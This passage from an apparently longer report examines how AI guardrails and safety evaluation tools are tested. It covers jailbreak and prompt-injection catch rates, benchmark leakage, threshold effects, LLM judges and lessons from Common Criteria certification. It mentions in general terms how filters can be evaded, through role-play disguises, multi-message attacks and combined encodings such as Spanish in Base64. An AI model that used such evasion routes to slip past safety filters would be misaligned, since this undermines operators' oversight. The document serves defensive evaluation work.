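| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.6% | 14.4% |
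| Prompt injection | PIGuard (specialised) | 92.1% | 0.3% |

The best products of both kinds did about equally well on plain requests, but the specialised ones were typically about five times as fast. Ranking the products by catch rate alone would put Lakera Guard first on jailbreaks, even though it flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts.

The harmless prompts in this test were requests written in the form of a jailbreak, such as a cooking question inside an elaborate role-play, so that figure does not mean that Lakera Guard would block four out of five ordinary messages. Flagging these prompts is a mistake if the buyer wants to block only harmful requests, but a buyer who wants to know about every attempted jailbreak might count many of the flags as correct. A listing therefore has to state what the tester counted as harmful.

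Qwen3Guard's 0.0% false alarm rate comes from 300 harmless prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 1%. The researchers repeated this part of the test five times, but with the same prompts. One of the jailbreak collections has about 9,000 prompts, all disguised versions of only 11 requests. Just one of the 11 is harmless, so the false alarm rate on that collection describes how guardrails react to hundreds of versions of a single request.

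Waibl and colleagues also found that their own test data may have favored one guardrail. In a first run, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97% and won by a wide margin. Another Mistral model had generated the artificial prompts, and the researchers suspected that the winner was responding to that model's style. After an unrelated model paraphrased those prompts, the winner's score fell to 94%, while no other guardrail's score changed much. Three points would be enough to reorder the top of most rankings, so a registry should ask who or what wrote the test prompts.

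Specialised products did much worse on an earlier version of the benchmark. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) reports that they sometimes caught almost none of the harmful questions that testers asked directly. Both the products and the prompts have changed since, so the improvement could come from either.

### Prompts that a guardrail has not seen

Another weakness of public test prompts is that a guardrail's developer may have trained it on them, deliberately or not. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looked for signs of this by testing ten downloadable guardrail models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as something legitimate. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model on the public prompts, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8%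 of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

These figures are for accuracy, and the two sets had very different mixes. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that seldom flags anything would therefore lose accuracy on the new set even if its catch rate stayed the same. Young also gives each model's overall results for harmful and harmless prompts, from which it is possible to work out roughly what happened to the catch rates:

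| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Catch rate, public | Catch rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model got right. Qwen3Guard did get much worse, because its catch rate fell by more than half. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but its catch rate hardly changed. It missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets, and its accuracy fell because the proportion of harmful to harmless prompts changed.

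A guardrail's result on new prompts seems to matter more than how small the gap is between its results on public and new prompts, which Young recommends as the main criterion. A guardrail that flagged prompts at random would have no gap in its catch rate. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and the smaller LlamaGuard-3-1B did best on new prompts, where each scored about 50%, but both failed to clear about a third of the harmless prompts in the full test.

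Some of these failures were unreadable answers rather than wrong verdicts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B correctly flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts, let 12.5% through, and apparently gave no readable verdict on the remaining 38% or so. Young counted such answers as errors, while Waibl and colleagues left them out. This choice can change a guardrail's score by tens of points, so a listing should say which rule the tester used.

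The new set was small, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and its author may have favoured attacks that seemed likely to succeed. Neither problem plausibly explains a fall of more than 50 points in accuracy, but the cause remains uncertain. Qwen3Guard may have been trained on the public prompts, or the new prompts may have been harder.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, avoided this uncertainty by using the same prompts in both tests. Fomin, who works at the security firm Zenity, trained detectors that read a language model's internal signals, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public collections. In the usual test, a detector trains on part of every collection and is scored on the rest. In the stricter test, it trains on all the collections except one and is scored on the one left out, and the researcher repeats this for each collection.

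The measure was AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. The detector based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one. For detectors based on three other models, AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165. Both tests used the same prompts, so harder prompts cannot explain the drops.

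The drop probably happened because each collection has its own style. Six of the collections contain only harmful prompts and five only harmless ones, so a detector can do well by learning, for example, that anything laid out like an office email from the Enron collection is harmless. When Fomin trained a separate program to guess which collection a prompt came from, it was right 96.6% of the time. But removing the signals suspected of causing the drop barely changed the detector's results, so Fomin does not claim to have proved that they caused it.

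Results also varied widely around the average. On one collection of attacks against AI agents, the Llama-based detector caught 98.9% with no prior exposure to the collection, and a detector based on a small Qwen model caught none. A registry that asks for results on "unseen" prompts should therefore require prompts from a source the vendor has not used, because prompts held back from a familiar collection are a much easier test.

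### What a result has to name

An error rate applies to one version of a product, with one set of settings, on one kind of input. The kind of attack matters especially. Fomin also tested two of Meta's guardrails. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of openly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. Prompt Guard 2 caught only 36.7% of the openly harmful requests but every attempt to extract a system's hidden instructions. A single catch rate for either product would depend mostly on which prompts the tester chose.

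Many guardrails score each message and flag those above a threshold, which the customer can often change. When Fomin raised the threshold of the Llama-based detector from 0.5 to 0.9, its false alarm rate fell from 6.8% to 3.7%, but the share of jailbreaks it caught fell from 71.2% to 59.5%. The two rates have to come from the same threshold. Otherwise, someone could truthfully advertise a catch rate of 71.2% and a false alarm rate of 3.7%, although no setting gives both.

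General-purpose language models used as guardrails often have no such threshold, but the wording of their instructions has a similar effect. Fomin gave one model four different sets of instructions for spotting attacks hidden in documents and other outside data. Its catch rate ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false alarms, to 93%, with 18.9% false alarms. The instructions with the highest catch rate also led it to flag 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection. Wording affects some specialised products more than others. Across the seven prompt templates Young tried, the accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard's stayed within one percentage point.

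Test results need to name the exact version tested because newer or larger models aren't reliably better. In BELLS-O, GPT-5.4 caught 86.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 90.5% for the older GPT-5.2, though it had fewer false alarms. Young found that the small versions of both ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard 3 were more accurate than the large ones. Young also tested only English prompts and cites earlier research in which guardrails did worse in other languages, so a buyer whose customers write in Arabic can conclude little from Young's results.

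### Whether an evaluation tool measures what its name says

A tester who has labeled prompts as harmful or harmless can check a guardrail's decisions against those labels. An evaluation tool cannot be checked this way, because nobody knows a model's true level of safety or fairness. Its developer has to argue that the score measures the quality the tool is named for. Researchers use the term "construct validity", from psychological testing, for how well a score measures the intended quality.

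A safety benchmark that only counts how often a model refuses harmful requests, for example, would give full marks to a model that refuses everything. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, separates several kinds of evidence that could reveal such a problem. For a test of resistance to jailbreaks, they come down to these questions:

- Do the prompts cover the main types of jailbreak?
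- Do the scores agree with those from other jailbreak tests?
- Do they differ from scores for something else, such as general ability?
- Do they predict how the model behaves after release?

A tool also needs to be reliable, which means that it gives about the same result when someone repeats the measurement under the same conditions. Reliability is not enough, because the refusal count might come out the same every time and still be a poor measure of safety.

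Developers often provide little of this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences, with 29 experts answering a fixed set of questions about each paper. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers give "harmlessness" as a typical example. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Without such tests or estimates, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck.

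Another weakness is how developers choose test questions. About 12% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

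The review covers what the papers report, so a sound benchmark with a poorly written paper would lower its assessment of the field. The reviewers were also not very consistent. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only about 8% of the benchmarks were about alignment, and the review left out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference. But its findings probably apply to safety benchmarks too, since the central terms in safety are among the most disputed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compares the scores of 56 benchmarks with one another, also reports limitations in safety benchmarks.

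Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist that a registry could adapt for its submission form. Among other things, developers would define what they measure and what they leave out, explain how they chose the questions, report uncertainty and analyse the errors.

### Agreement between automated judges and people

A language model graded at least some of the answers in 17.1% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. An automated judge is cheap, but its grading needs to be checked separately from the rest of the benchmark. The usual check is to have people grade a sample of the same answers and compare their grades with the model's.

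Simple percentages of agreement can mislead for the same reason that accuracy does. If people consider 95 of 100 answers harmless, a judge that calls every answer harmless agrees with them 95% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the judge in the example, the observed and expected agreement are both 0.95, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. People don't agree perfectly with one another, so the kappa between human labelers gives a sense of what a judge could achieve. It was 0.89 for the labels on Young's 145 new prompts, which is very high. It would probably be lower for subtler qualities, such as whether a reply is manipulative.

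The OECD's catalogue lists EduFair-Bench, which tests whether AI tutors treat students differently according to their background. The entry describes the benchmark's judge as "validated against human annotators". The entry for TrustEval, a toolkit for testing generative models, mentions a judge but no such validation. Neither entry includes a kappa or the number of answers that people graded, although both would fit in a few words.

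### The World Privacy Forum review

*Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a World Privacy Forum report, examines the measures in AI governance tools that governments and international organisations publish. It surveys more than 30 documents, software packages and collections for making AI trustworthy, 18 of which met its definition of an AI governance tool. Seven of the 18 mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three disputed measures: the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME.

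The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 American guidelines on hiring. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group, enforcement agencies generally take this as evidence of discrimination. In the earlier loan example, where 60% of men and 45% of women were approved, the ratio is 75%, so the lender would fail. But under the guidelines the rule is a rough indicator, because smaller differences can amount to discrimination and larger ones may not.

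Kaye and Dixon object to software that turns this indicator into a pass mark, often for decisions outside hiring or outside the United States. The rule ignores differences between applicants and can miss serious gaps. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 80% of another would pass with a ratio of 0.82, even though it rejects the second group ten times as often.

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining a model's individual decisions. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1951 for sharing credit among players in a cooperative game. In a model of Californian house prices, it might give the local median income a value of +0.92 and the age of the houses −0.22. These values depend partly on which inputs the analyst treats as separate. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP could not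 correctly say what its values meant. The values are neither the precise reason for a decision nor advice on how to change it, though people may mistake them for either.

LIME randomly varies a single case, records how the complicated model responds and fits a much simpler model to those responses. Because the variations are random, a second run on the same case can produce a different explanation, so LIME can fail the basic test of reliability. Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate its results. Both methods may still help developers find bugs, but they become a problem when an organisation presents their output to a regulator or a rejected applicant as the explanation.

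The disputed measures can be hard to spot. Only one of the 18 tools names the four-fifths rule, but others refer to software packages that build on it, such as AI Fairness 360, which IBM originally developed. Singapore's AI Verify software includes a component that uses SHAP.

The OECD catalogue counts as one of the seven, although it is a collection. Kaye and Dixon say in their main findings that at least 12 of its items feature disputed measures, but their appendix lists 15. The lower figure seems to cover only the items that concern SHAP, LIME or related methods, leaving out three fairness packages. Kaye later told Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, that the OECD had reportedly acknowledged the problem and talked about improving documentation.

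The review is good evidence that public bodies had published or catalogued questionable measures without adequate warnings, but it doesn't reliably show how common the practice is. The 18 tools weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, seven out of 18 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

The count also gives equal weight to very different kinds of mention. A US government framework is among the seven because it mentions AI Fairness 360 as an example of available guidance, although the package has many functions and the criticism concerns only one. Singapore's central bank is also counted, even though one of its documents warns that SHAP and LIME may themselves introduce bias. Arguably, a responsible publisher should mention the methods with a warning like this. The review did not measure whether anyone used the methods wrongly as a result, or whether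 anyone was harmed.

These qualifications disappeared when others repeated the figure. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that "as much as 38%" of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. The figure was the share of 18 selected tools that "mention, recommend or incorporate" such metrics, but the roadmap says "utilise" and applies the figure to AI governance tools in general. The roadmap also cites it as evidence about assurance tools on the market, although the 18 were mostly guidance and frameworks from public bodies. The roadmap comes from DSIT, and according to Kaye and Dixon, some case studies in DSIT's portfolio mention SHAP.

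### A ladder of evidence

A registry can show what kind of evidence supports each listing, even if it can't require the best possible evidence for every tool. The levels of evidence below are for guardrails, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it adds | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's statement | A claim that others can hold the vendor to | Everything about performance |
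| Vendor's own test, with method and error rates | Numbers that others can try to reproduce | Whether the vendor chose easy prompts or left out bad results |
| Independent test on public prompts | A tester with less reason to favour the product | Whether the guardrail has trained on the prompts |
| Independent test on unseen prompts | An estimate of performance on new material | Whether the prompts resemble the buyer's traffic |
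| Field results | False alarms, delays and costs in real use | How many harmful messages got through |

A high level does not make up for a small or badly chosen sample, so a listing should give the number of prompts at every level. Young's test on new prompts belongs to the fourth level, but it used only 145 prompts, so it can detect little more than a collapse in performance. BELLS-O falls between the third and fourth levels because it combines public collections with the researchers' own prompts. The researchers have since released their own data to approved users, so a future version of a guardrail may have trained on it. Testers need a steady supply of new prompts to stay at the fourth level. Neither study includes field results.

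Evidence for evaluation tools progresses in a similar way. The first step up from a bare description is evidence that the tool gives consistent results and that any automated judge's ratings match people's. Next, an independent team reproduces the scores and compares them with those from related tests. The strongest evidence would be that models with better scores cause fewer problems in use.

Field results rank highest for guardrails because they come from real users and real attackers, but they reveal false alarms much better than missed harmful messages. In the example of 100,000 messages, staff who read the 1,094 alarms will soon find that 999 are wrong. The five harmful messages that the guardrail missed are among the 98,906 it let through, and staff who read 1,000 of these at random have about a 95% chance of finding none of the five. By the rule of dividing three by the number of trials,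 finding none would show only that no more than about 0.3% of the unflagged messages are harmful. That result would be consistent with nearly 300 misses and a catch rate of only about 24%.

A company that wants a better estimate can send its own harmful test messages through the live guardrail. It then knows how many it sent, but it has to guess what real attackers would write.

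## What a laboratory certificate covers: the record of Common Criteria

Most buyers cannot run such tests. A registry could instead require each tool to pass an evaluation at an independent laboratory, as governments do for firewalls, operating systems and smart cards under Common Criteria. National bodies have issued Common Criteria certificates since about 2000. The evaluations often take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but each certificate covers less of a product than buyers tend to assume.

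### One evaluation, step by step

The vendor starts by writing a Security Target, the only document against which the laboratory examines the product. It states the product's security claims. For a router, one claim might be that the device refuses outdated encryption. The Security Target also defines which part of the product the laboratory will evaluate. Everything outside that part belongs to the "operational environment", which the laboratory assumes works as described.

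Next, an evaluator at a licensed laboratory chosen and paid by the vendor sets up the product by following the vendor's instructions. Patel (2026) describes this work in *SoK*, drawing on experience evaluating network and server products at an American laboratory. Before the tests begin, the evaluator has to reach one exact configuration, with certain features on and others off. To check the claim about encryption, the evaluator offers the router one method at a time and records which ones it accepts. Other tests involve wrong passwords, broken digital certificates and a reboot to see whether the settings survive. The evaluator also searches for known vulnerabilities and tries to exploit any that seem to apply.

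A national body then reviews the laboratory's work. In the United States this is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). FMV, the defence agency that runs Sweden's scheme, calls the assessment of the product "evaluation" and the national body's oversight of that assessment "certification". If the product passes, the national body issues a certificate and publishes the Security Target with a certification report. The laboratory's detailed technical report stays confidential.

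A certificate applies to one version of a product in one configuration. A June 2026 entry in sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a public database of certificates, is for Junos OS 24.2R2, an operating system for Juniper's network equipment, on EX4400 series switches. The certificate does not cover the next release, other hardware, or a switch whose administrator has turned on a feature that is off in the evaluated configuration. It also does not mean that the product is free of vulnerabilities.

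The governments behind the standard warn purchasers in CCRA's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) that an evaluation is meaningful only in the context of the properties evaluated and the methods used. NATO advises buyers to read both the Security Target and the certification report before deciding whether a product meets their needs.

### Assurance levels and Protection Profiles

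Many certificates carry an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from 1 to 7. A higher level means the evaluator examined the product more thoroughly, with more evidence about its design and development. It does not mean the product has more security functions, so a firewall with two claimed functions can hold a higher level than one with twenty.

A Protection Profile is a shared set of requirements for one class of product, such as network devices, and isn't based on any particular product. It makes products in that class easier to compare. Under "strict conformance", a Security Target has to include every requirement in the profile and may add others. Under "exact conformance", all its requirements have to come from the profile.

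The United States has moved from levels to exact conformance. In 2007 and 2008, NIAP still accepted products that met either a US government profile or EAL 4 (NIAP, 2008). According to Black Box, an equipment vendor, NIAP stopped accepting evaluations by level in 2013. NIAP was the technical editor of CCRA's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), which updated the 2017 trial rules for exact conformance. The 2022 edition of Common Criteria made these rules part of the standard.

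NIAP (2023) promotes the newer approach to vendors as more predictable, faster and cheaper. Profiles come with prescribed tests, so a vendor can know in advance what the laboratory will do. Under the rules for network devices, written by the technical community ND iTC, a product fails overall if the laboratory cannot successfully complete even one prescribed activity, apart from rare exceptions that the national body must approve.

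In return, the United States gave up grading products by how deeply they were examined. Two certified products in the same class have met the same requirements, but a vendor can't use the certificate to show that its product withstood a deeper examination. Unusual functions also go untested if the profile has no requirement for them. Much of the world still uses levels, but according to CCRA's *Certified Products*, governments recognize each other's certificates only at levels 1 and 2, or up to level 4 for products that follow an internationally developed profile.

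A profile for guardrails would be attractive mainly because vendors would no longer choose the test, so buyers could compare two vendors' catch rates.

### Nine classes of failure

Patel sorts the problems that recur in Common Criteria evaluations into nine classes, roughly in the order in which the work happens.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The boundary is too wide, too narrow, or leaves important functions to other systems | The vendor relies on the customer's directory server to check passwords |
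| Profile conformance | The product lacks something the profile demands | A device cannot store its own audit logs |
| Requirement coverage | The product does not do what the Security Target claims | A device accepts an old protocol that it should reject |
| Assurance evidence | The records do not support the verdict | A recording shows that a login failed but not why |
| Cryptography | The vendor cannot account for parts it got from others | A chip supplier will not explain how the chip generates random numbers |
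| Functional testing | The tests reach less of the product than the certificate implies | The laboratory tests a modified build |
| Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack | The evaluator looks only for flaws that a basic attacker could exploit |
| Guidance | The instructions do not lead to the tested configuration, or administrators never read them | A secure setting disappears after a reboot |
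| Drift | The product or its settings change after certification | A security patch creates a version without a certificate |

Patel draws on experience at one laboratory under the American scheme between 2019 and 2021, mostly testing cryptographic functions. Client confidentiality ruled out examples from that work, so every named case comes from public documents. A registry can use the taxonomy to decide what to look for, but because it gives no frequencies, the registry can't tell whether overly narrow boundaries affect one certificate in five or one in five hundred.

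Patel attributes seven of the classes to decisions that vendors could make differently, and the other two, vulnerability analysis and drift, to how Common Criteria works.

### Functions outside the boundary

A vendor can leave the difficult parts of a product outside the evaluation boundary and still earn a valid certificate for the rest. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect anything to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface, which many buyers would expect the certificate to cover.

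*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes a more expensive example from banking. The IBM 4758, a module for storing encryption keys, had a certificate at the highest level of FIPS 140, the encryption standard that the CMVP uses. Layers of sensor mesh, hard resin, and temperature and X-ray detectors protected the module from being opened. But the evaluation did not cover the IBM software that controlled how operators could use the keys, which had a flaw that made the physical protection irrelevant.

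The software let operators copy an important 112-bit key out of the module only if they encrypted it with another 112-bit key, because an attacker could find a 56-bit key by trying every possibility. But a 112-bit key consists of two 56-bit halves, and the software did not bind them together. An attacker could therefore get the module to generate two 56-bit keys, find both by trial (which took two days in 2001) and join them into a 112-bit key. The module would then export the bank's other keys, encrypted with a key the attacker knew.

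A vendor can also narrow an evaluation by assuming that other systems will handle some functions, as with the directory server that checks passwords. Patel points out that each such assumption may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to test.

NIAP changed its rules in February 2025 to prevent some of this. An evaluation must now include the product's core functionality, defined as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, from the testing laboratory atsec, warns vendors that NIAP may, for example, ask why an evaluation of a product with wireless connectivity omits the requirements for wireless clients.

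An AI registry could copy this core-functionality rule almost word for word. Suppose a vendor submits a guardrail for testing only on messages that users type, but sells it mainly to protect AI agents, which encounter many attacks in web pages and emails. The vendor would have to submit it for testing on web pages and emails too.

### Claims the product does not meet

Even within a sensible boundary, a product may not do what the vendor claims. Patel describes a device that supports nine encryption options, although its Security Target lists twelve. Another device accepts a digital certificate that depends on an invalid one, although the vendor claimed that it checks the whole chain.

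Such claims are usually honest mistakes. Vendors copy them from the Security Target for an earlier product, or write them from a specification sheet instead of the software they ship. Sometimes the function exists, but following the vendor's instructions for reaching the certified configuration switches it off. The laboratory often discovers the mistake halfway through testing, when correcting it also requires another review. The tests are public, so Patel advises vendors to run them on their own release first.

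Laboratory testing is best at catching these errors, because someone outside the company checks each claim against the product's behaviour and not just the vendor's website.

The comparison is harder when the correct behaviour is a refusal. If an evaluator types a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the device closed the connection, but an unrelated fault might have caused that. Guardrail testers have a similar problem. A filter that blocks a jailbreak may have detected the harmful request or only the role-play around it. To find out, the tester has to send harmless requests in the same role-play. Waibl and colleagues did this, and Lakera Guard flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests.

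### Tests that are thin where testing is hard

A laboratory can complete every prescribed test and still examine some functions much less than others. Many network devices, for example, act as a server in some encrypted connections and as a client in others. When the device is the server, the evaluator's computer starts each connection and can vary one detail at a time. When it is the client, the device starts the connection and may offer no way to control the details. Patel sometimes had to copy testing software onto the device and run it there. Both sides get the same pass even though the client side tends to be tested less thoroughly.

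Some failures are hard to produce in a test. A vendor may promise that a device will shut down if its source of random numbers breaks, but the evaluator usually can't break that source from outside. The vendor then supplies a special build that simulates the fault, so the laboratory tests something slightly different from the product on sale. The prescribed tests also check one requirement at a time, so they do not show how two functions behave together.

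It is easy to test a prompt filter on single messages in English, because a tester can take thousands from public collections and score them in an afternoon. Testing an attack that develops over twenty messages, or one that sits in a document an agent retrieves, takes much more work because the tester has to build an application around the filter. Tests are also likely to leave out combinations of techniques. A filter might recognise a harmful request in Spanish, and one in Base64 (a way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols), but miss a Spanish request in Base64.

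### How hard the evaluator tries to break in

For vulnerability analysis and penetration testing in evaluations based on profiles, Patel writes, the evaluator searches public sources for known vulnerabilities that might affect the product, then tests whether someone with "basic attack potential" could exploit them. That means an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. This is much less than the weeks of expert attack a buyer may imagine on reading that a product has passed.

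A product can therefore pass even though the evaluator knows of a weakness. The CCRA calls a weakness a "residual vulnerability" if exploiting it would take a stronger attacker than the evaluation anticipates. Whether it matters depends on who attacks the product, and Patel argues that products important enough to need certification attract stronger attackers. The deeper analysis at higher levels doesn't guarantee security either, since outside researchers found the ROCA flaw in chips with high-level certificates.

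The search also depends on knowing what to search for. An evaluator who doesn't know that a router contains an old encryption library will not look up that library's flaws. According to atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation*, NIAP made some search terms mandatory in May 2025 and set out which known vulnerabilities keep a product off its list. This should help with known flaws, but there is no equivalent procedure for unknown ones, and finding them depends heavily on the evaluator's skill and remaining time.

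Vulnerability analysis is the part of the taxonomy furthest from Patel's laboratory work, so the argument here relies mainly on the published rules and on well-known failures, one of which involved a paperclip.

### The payment terminal and the paperclip

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined two card terminals that were common in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each. At the time, British bank cards and terminals exchanged data, including the customer's PIN, without encryption. A criminal who could tap that connection had enough information to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash.

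Parts of the Ingenico terminal had elaborate defences. A switch detected anyone opening the case, a sensor mesh protected the circuit board from drilling, and resin encased the processor. But users could open a compartment at the back, meant for optional cards. From there, the researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a hole in the plastic and into a one-millimetre hole in the circuit board, where it touched the line that carried the card's data. The attack left no mark on the outside. They repeated it in a London shop for the BBC and obtained a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the alarm.

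Both terminals had passed Visa's evaluation. Visa required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or inserting a PIN-stealing bug would be detectable, take more than ten hours, or cost more than $25,000. The researchers concluded that neither terminal met any of these conditions. Attaching the tap took minutes with some practice.

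Patel uses the Ingenico terminal as the standard example of weak vulnerability analysis, in which nobody had thought of such a cheap attack. That explanation seems incomplete, because an earlier survey, written with help from Ingenico engineers, had already identified this class of vulnerability, and the terminal also failed an explicit requirement to detect or respond to PIN-tapping devices. Drimer and colleagues doubt that any cheap, compact terminal could have met that requirement, because a criminal might slip a thin circuit between the card and the reader. They had not built such a circuit, but if they are right, the laboratory should have reported that the requirement was unrealistic.

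The case is also weaker evidence against Common Criteria than it first appears, because the terminal never had a Common Criteria certificate, although Patel calls it certified. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no government body had reviewed the work. APACS, the British banks' trade association, approved the terminal on the basis of a confidential report and refused to name the laboratory. Murdoch and colleagues explain that APACS called such products "Common Criteria evaluated", though some vendors called them certified.

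Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson report in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that APACS kept its approval after learning of the attack. A government reviewer might also have missed the flaw, but a public report would at least have shown which attacks the laboratory tried. An AI registry that accepts evaluations "under" a recognised standard should therefore also ask who reviewed them.

### Known vulnerabilities in certified products

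Janovsky and colleagues tried to find out how many certified products have known vulnerabilities. They collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates and compared them with the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue of reported flaws.

The certificates and the flaw database have no identifier in common. A certificate has a title in ordinary words, while each flaw in the database comes with standard records of the affected products, including the vendor, product name and version. For each certificate, the researchers' program first selected records with the same vendor and the same major and minor version numbers. A certified version 5.1.2 could match a record for version 5.1, on the assumption that the two probably share their flaws. The program ignored product names shorter than four characters because they produce accidental matches.

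The program then compared the wording of each remaining record with the certificate's title. It reordered the words and counted the characters it would have to insert or delete to turn one text into the other. If the two were similar enough, it treated them as the same product and assigned that product every vulnerability listed for the record. Two researchers independently reviewed 100 certificates for which the program had found a match and judged 89% of the matches correct. This figure is the program's precision, so it doesn't account for matches the program missed.

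The program linked 88 of the active certificates (5.4%) and 274 of the archived ones (7.4%) to at least one known vulnerability.

The researchers regard the counts as a lower bound because some flaws never reach the database and others have incomplete product records. Only 684 certificates, or 13%, matched any product record, and the program could not find vulnerabilities for the rest. The problem was especially severe for smart cards, whose makers do not mainly use the database to report flaws. The researchers found only two smart card vulnerabilities, affecting 23 certificates, and excluded smart cards from the rest of their analysis.

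The counts of 88 and 274 seem to exclude smart cards that the totals include. Chips, smart cards and related products make up about a third of the certificates sec-certs now lists. If the proportion was similar then, about 10% of the other products had a match.

Other errors inflate the counts. About one match in nine was wrong. The program also ignored the boundary of each evaluation, so it would count a flaw in the camera's network interface even though the evaluation had assumed that interface was safe. It could not detect whether a vendor had already patched the certified version. About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the certification date, and the vendor or laboratory may have dealt with many of them. The counts probably understate how many certified products have ever had a known flaw, but the laboratories may have missed fewer flaws than the program counted.

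The study also compared products' assurance levels with their known vulnerabilities. The correlation between a product's level and its number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Products at higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities on average, but the correlation of −0.28 is moderate at best, and the level accounts for about 8% of the variation in severity rankings. Judging by the reported significance, the severity correlation is based on roughly 200 products, since a product without known vulnerabilities has no severity to average.

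Each level combines several requirements, and the researchers tested some of them individually. The depth of vulnerability analysis had a correlation of −0.34 with severity. Requirements for how carefully the vendor tracks versions and components had a similar correlation, −0.35. Good record-keeping may prevent serious flaws, or careful companies may be good at both keeping records and avoiding serious flaws.

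These correlations do not show whether a higher level makes a product safer. More than nine in ten certificates had no matched vulnerability, so a modest effect on the number of flaws would be hard to see. Popular products attract more people looking for flaws, as in the Scorecard studies. Vendors of different kinds of product also tend to seek different levels, and the correlations do not separate the effect of the level from that of the product. A buyer can reasonably conclude that choosing EAL 4 over EAL 2 is a poor way to avoid known vulnerabilities, but that it might affect how severe they are.

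### A scope statement for a prompt filter

The documents behind a Common Criteria certificate contain much of what a buyer needs to know about its limits, but Patel writes that buyers rarely open them. An AI registry could state those limits in the listing itself. The following statement does this for a hypothetical prompt filter called Sieve, with invented results.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
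| Version | Sieve 3.2.1, cloud service, tested 5–16 October 2026 |
| Function | Flags harmful requests in text that users type |
| Languages | English and Spanish |
| Threshold | 0.7, the default setting |
| Connected model | Example Model 4, with the vendor's standard instructions |
| Attacks tried | 1,200 direct requests; 800 jailbreaks, made by applying 16 known techniques to 50 requests; five days of attempts by two testers without access to Sieve's code |
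| Results | Catch rate: 94% for direct requests (1,128 of 1,200) and 71% for jailbreaks (568 of 800). False alarm rate: 0.8% (24 of 3,000 harmless prompts). The two testers found four further ways past the filter, which the vendor has not fixed |
| Exclusions | Other languages, images, attachments, retrieved documents, the model's replies, attacks spread over several messages, customers' own rules |

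Patel recommends that certified devices have a command that lets an administrator check whether the device is still in its evaluated configuration. Sieve could let its customers make the same check by returning its version and threshold with every verdict.

The harm Sieve lets through can depend on the connected model, even though Sieve checks the prompt before the model receives it. The model may be able to process an encoding or dialect that Sieve cannot, or process all of a long prompt when Sieve checks only the beginning. Sieve could therefore miss the same prompts with two different models and let through more harm with the more capable one.

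The line on attacks includes the testers' time and access so that readers don't mistake five days of testing for a determined attack. An attacker who could send Sieve 100,000 prompts and adjust them based on its verdicts might find many more ways past it.

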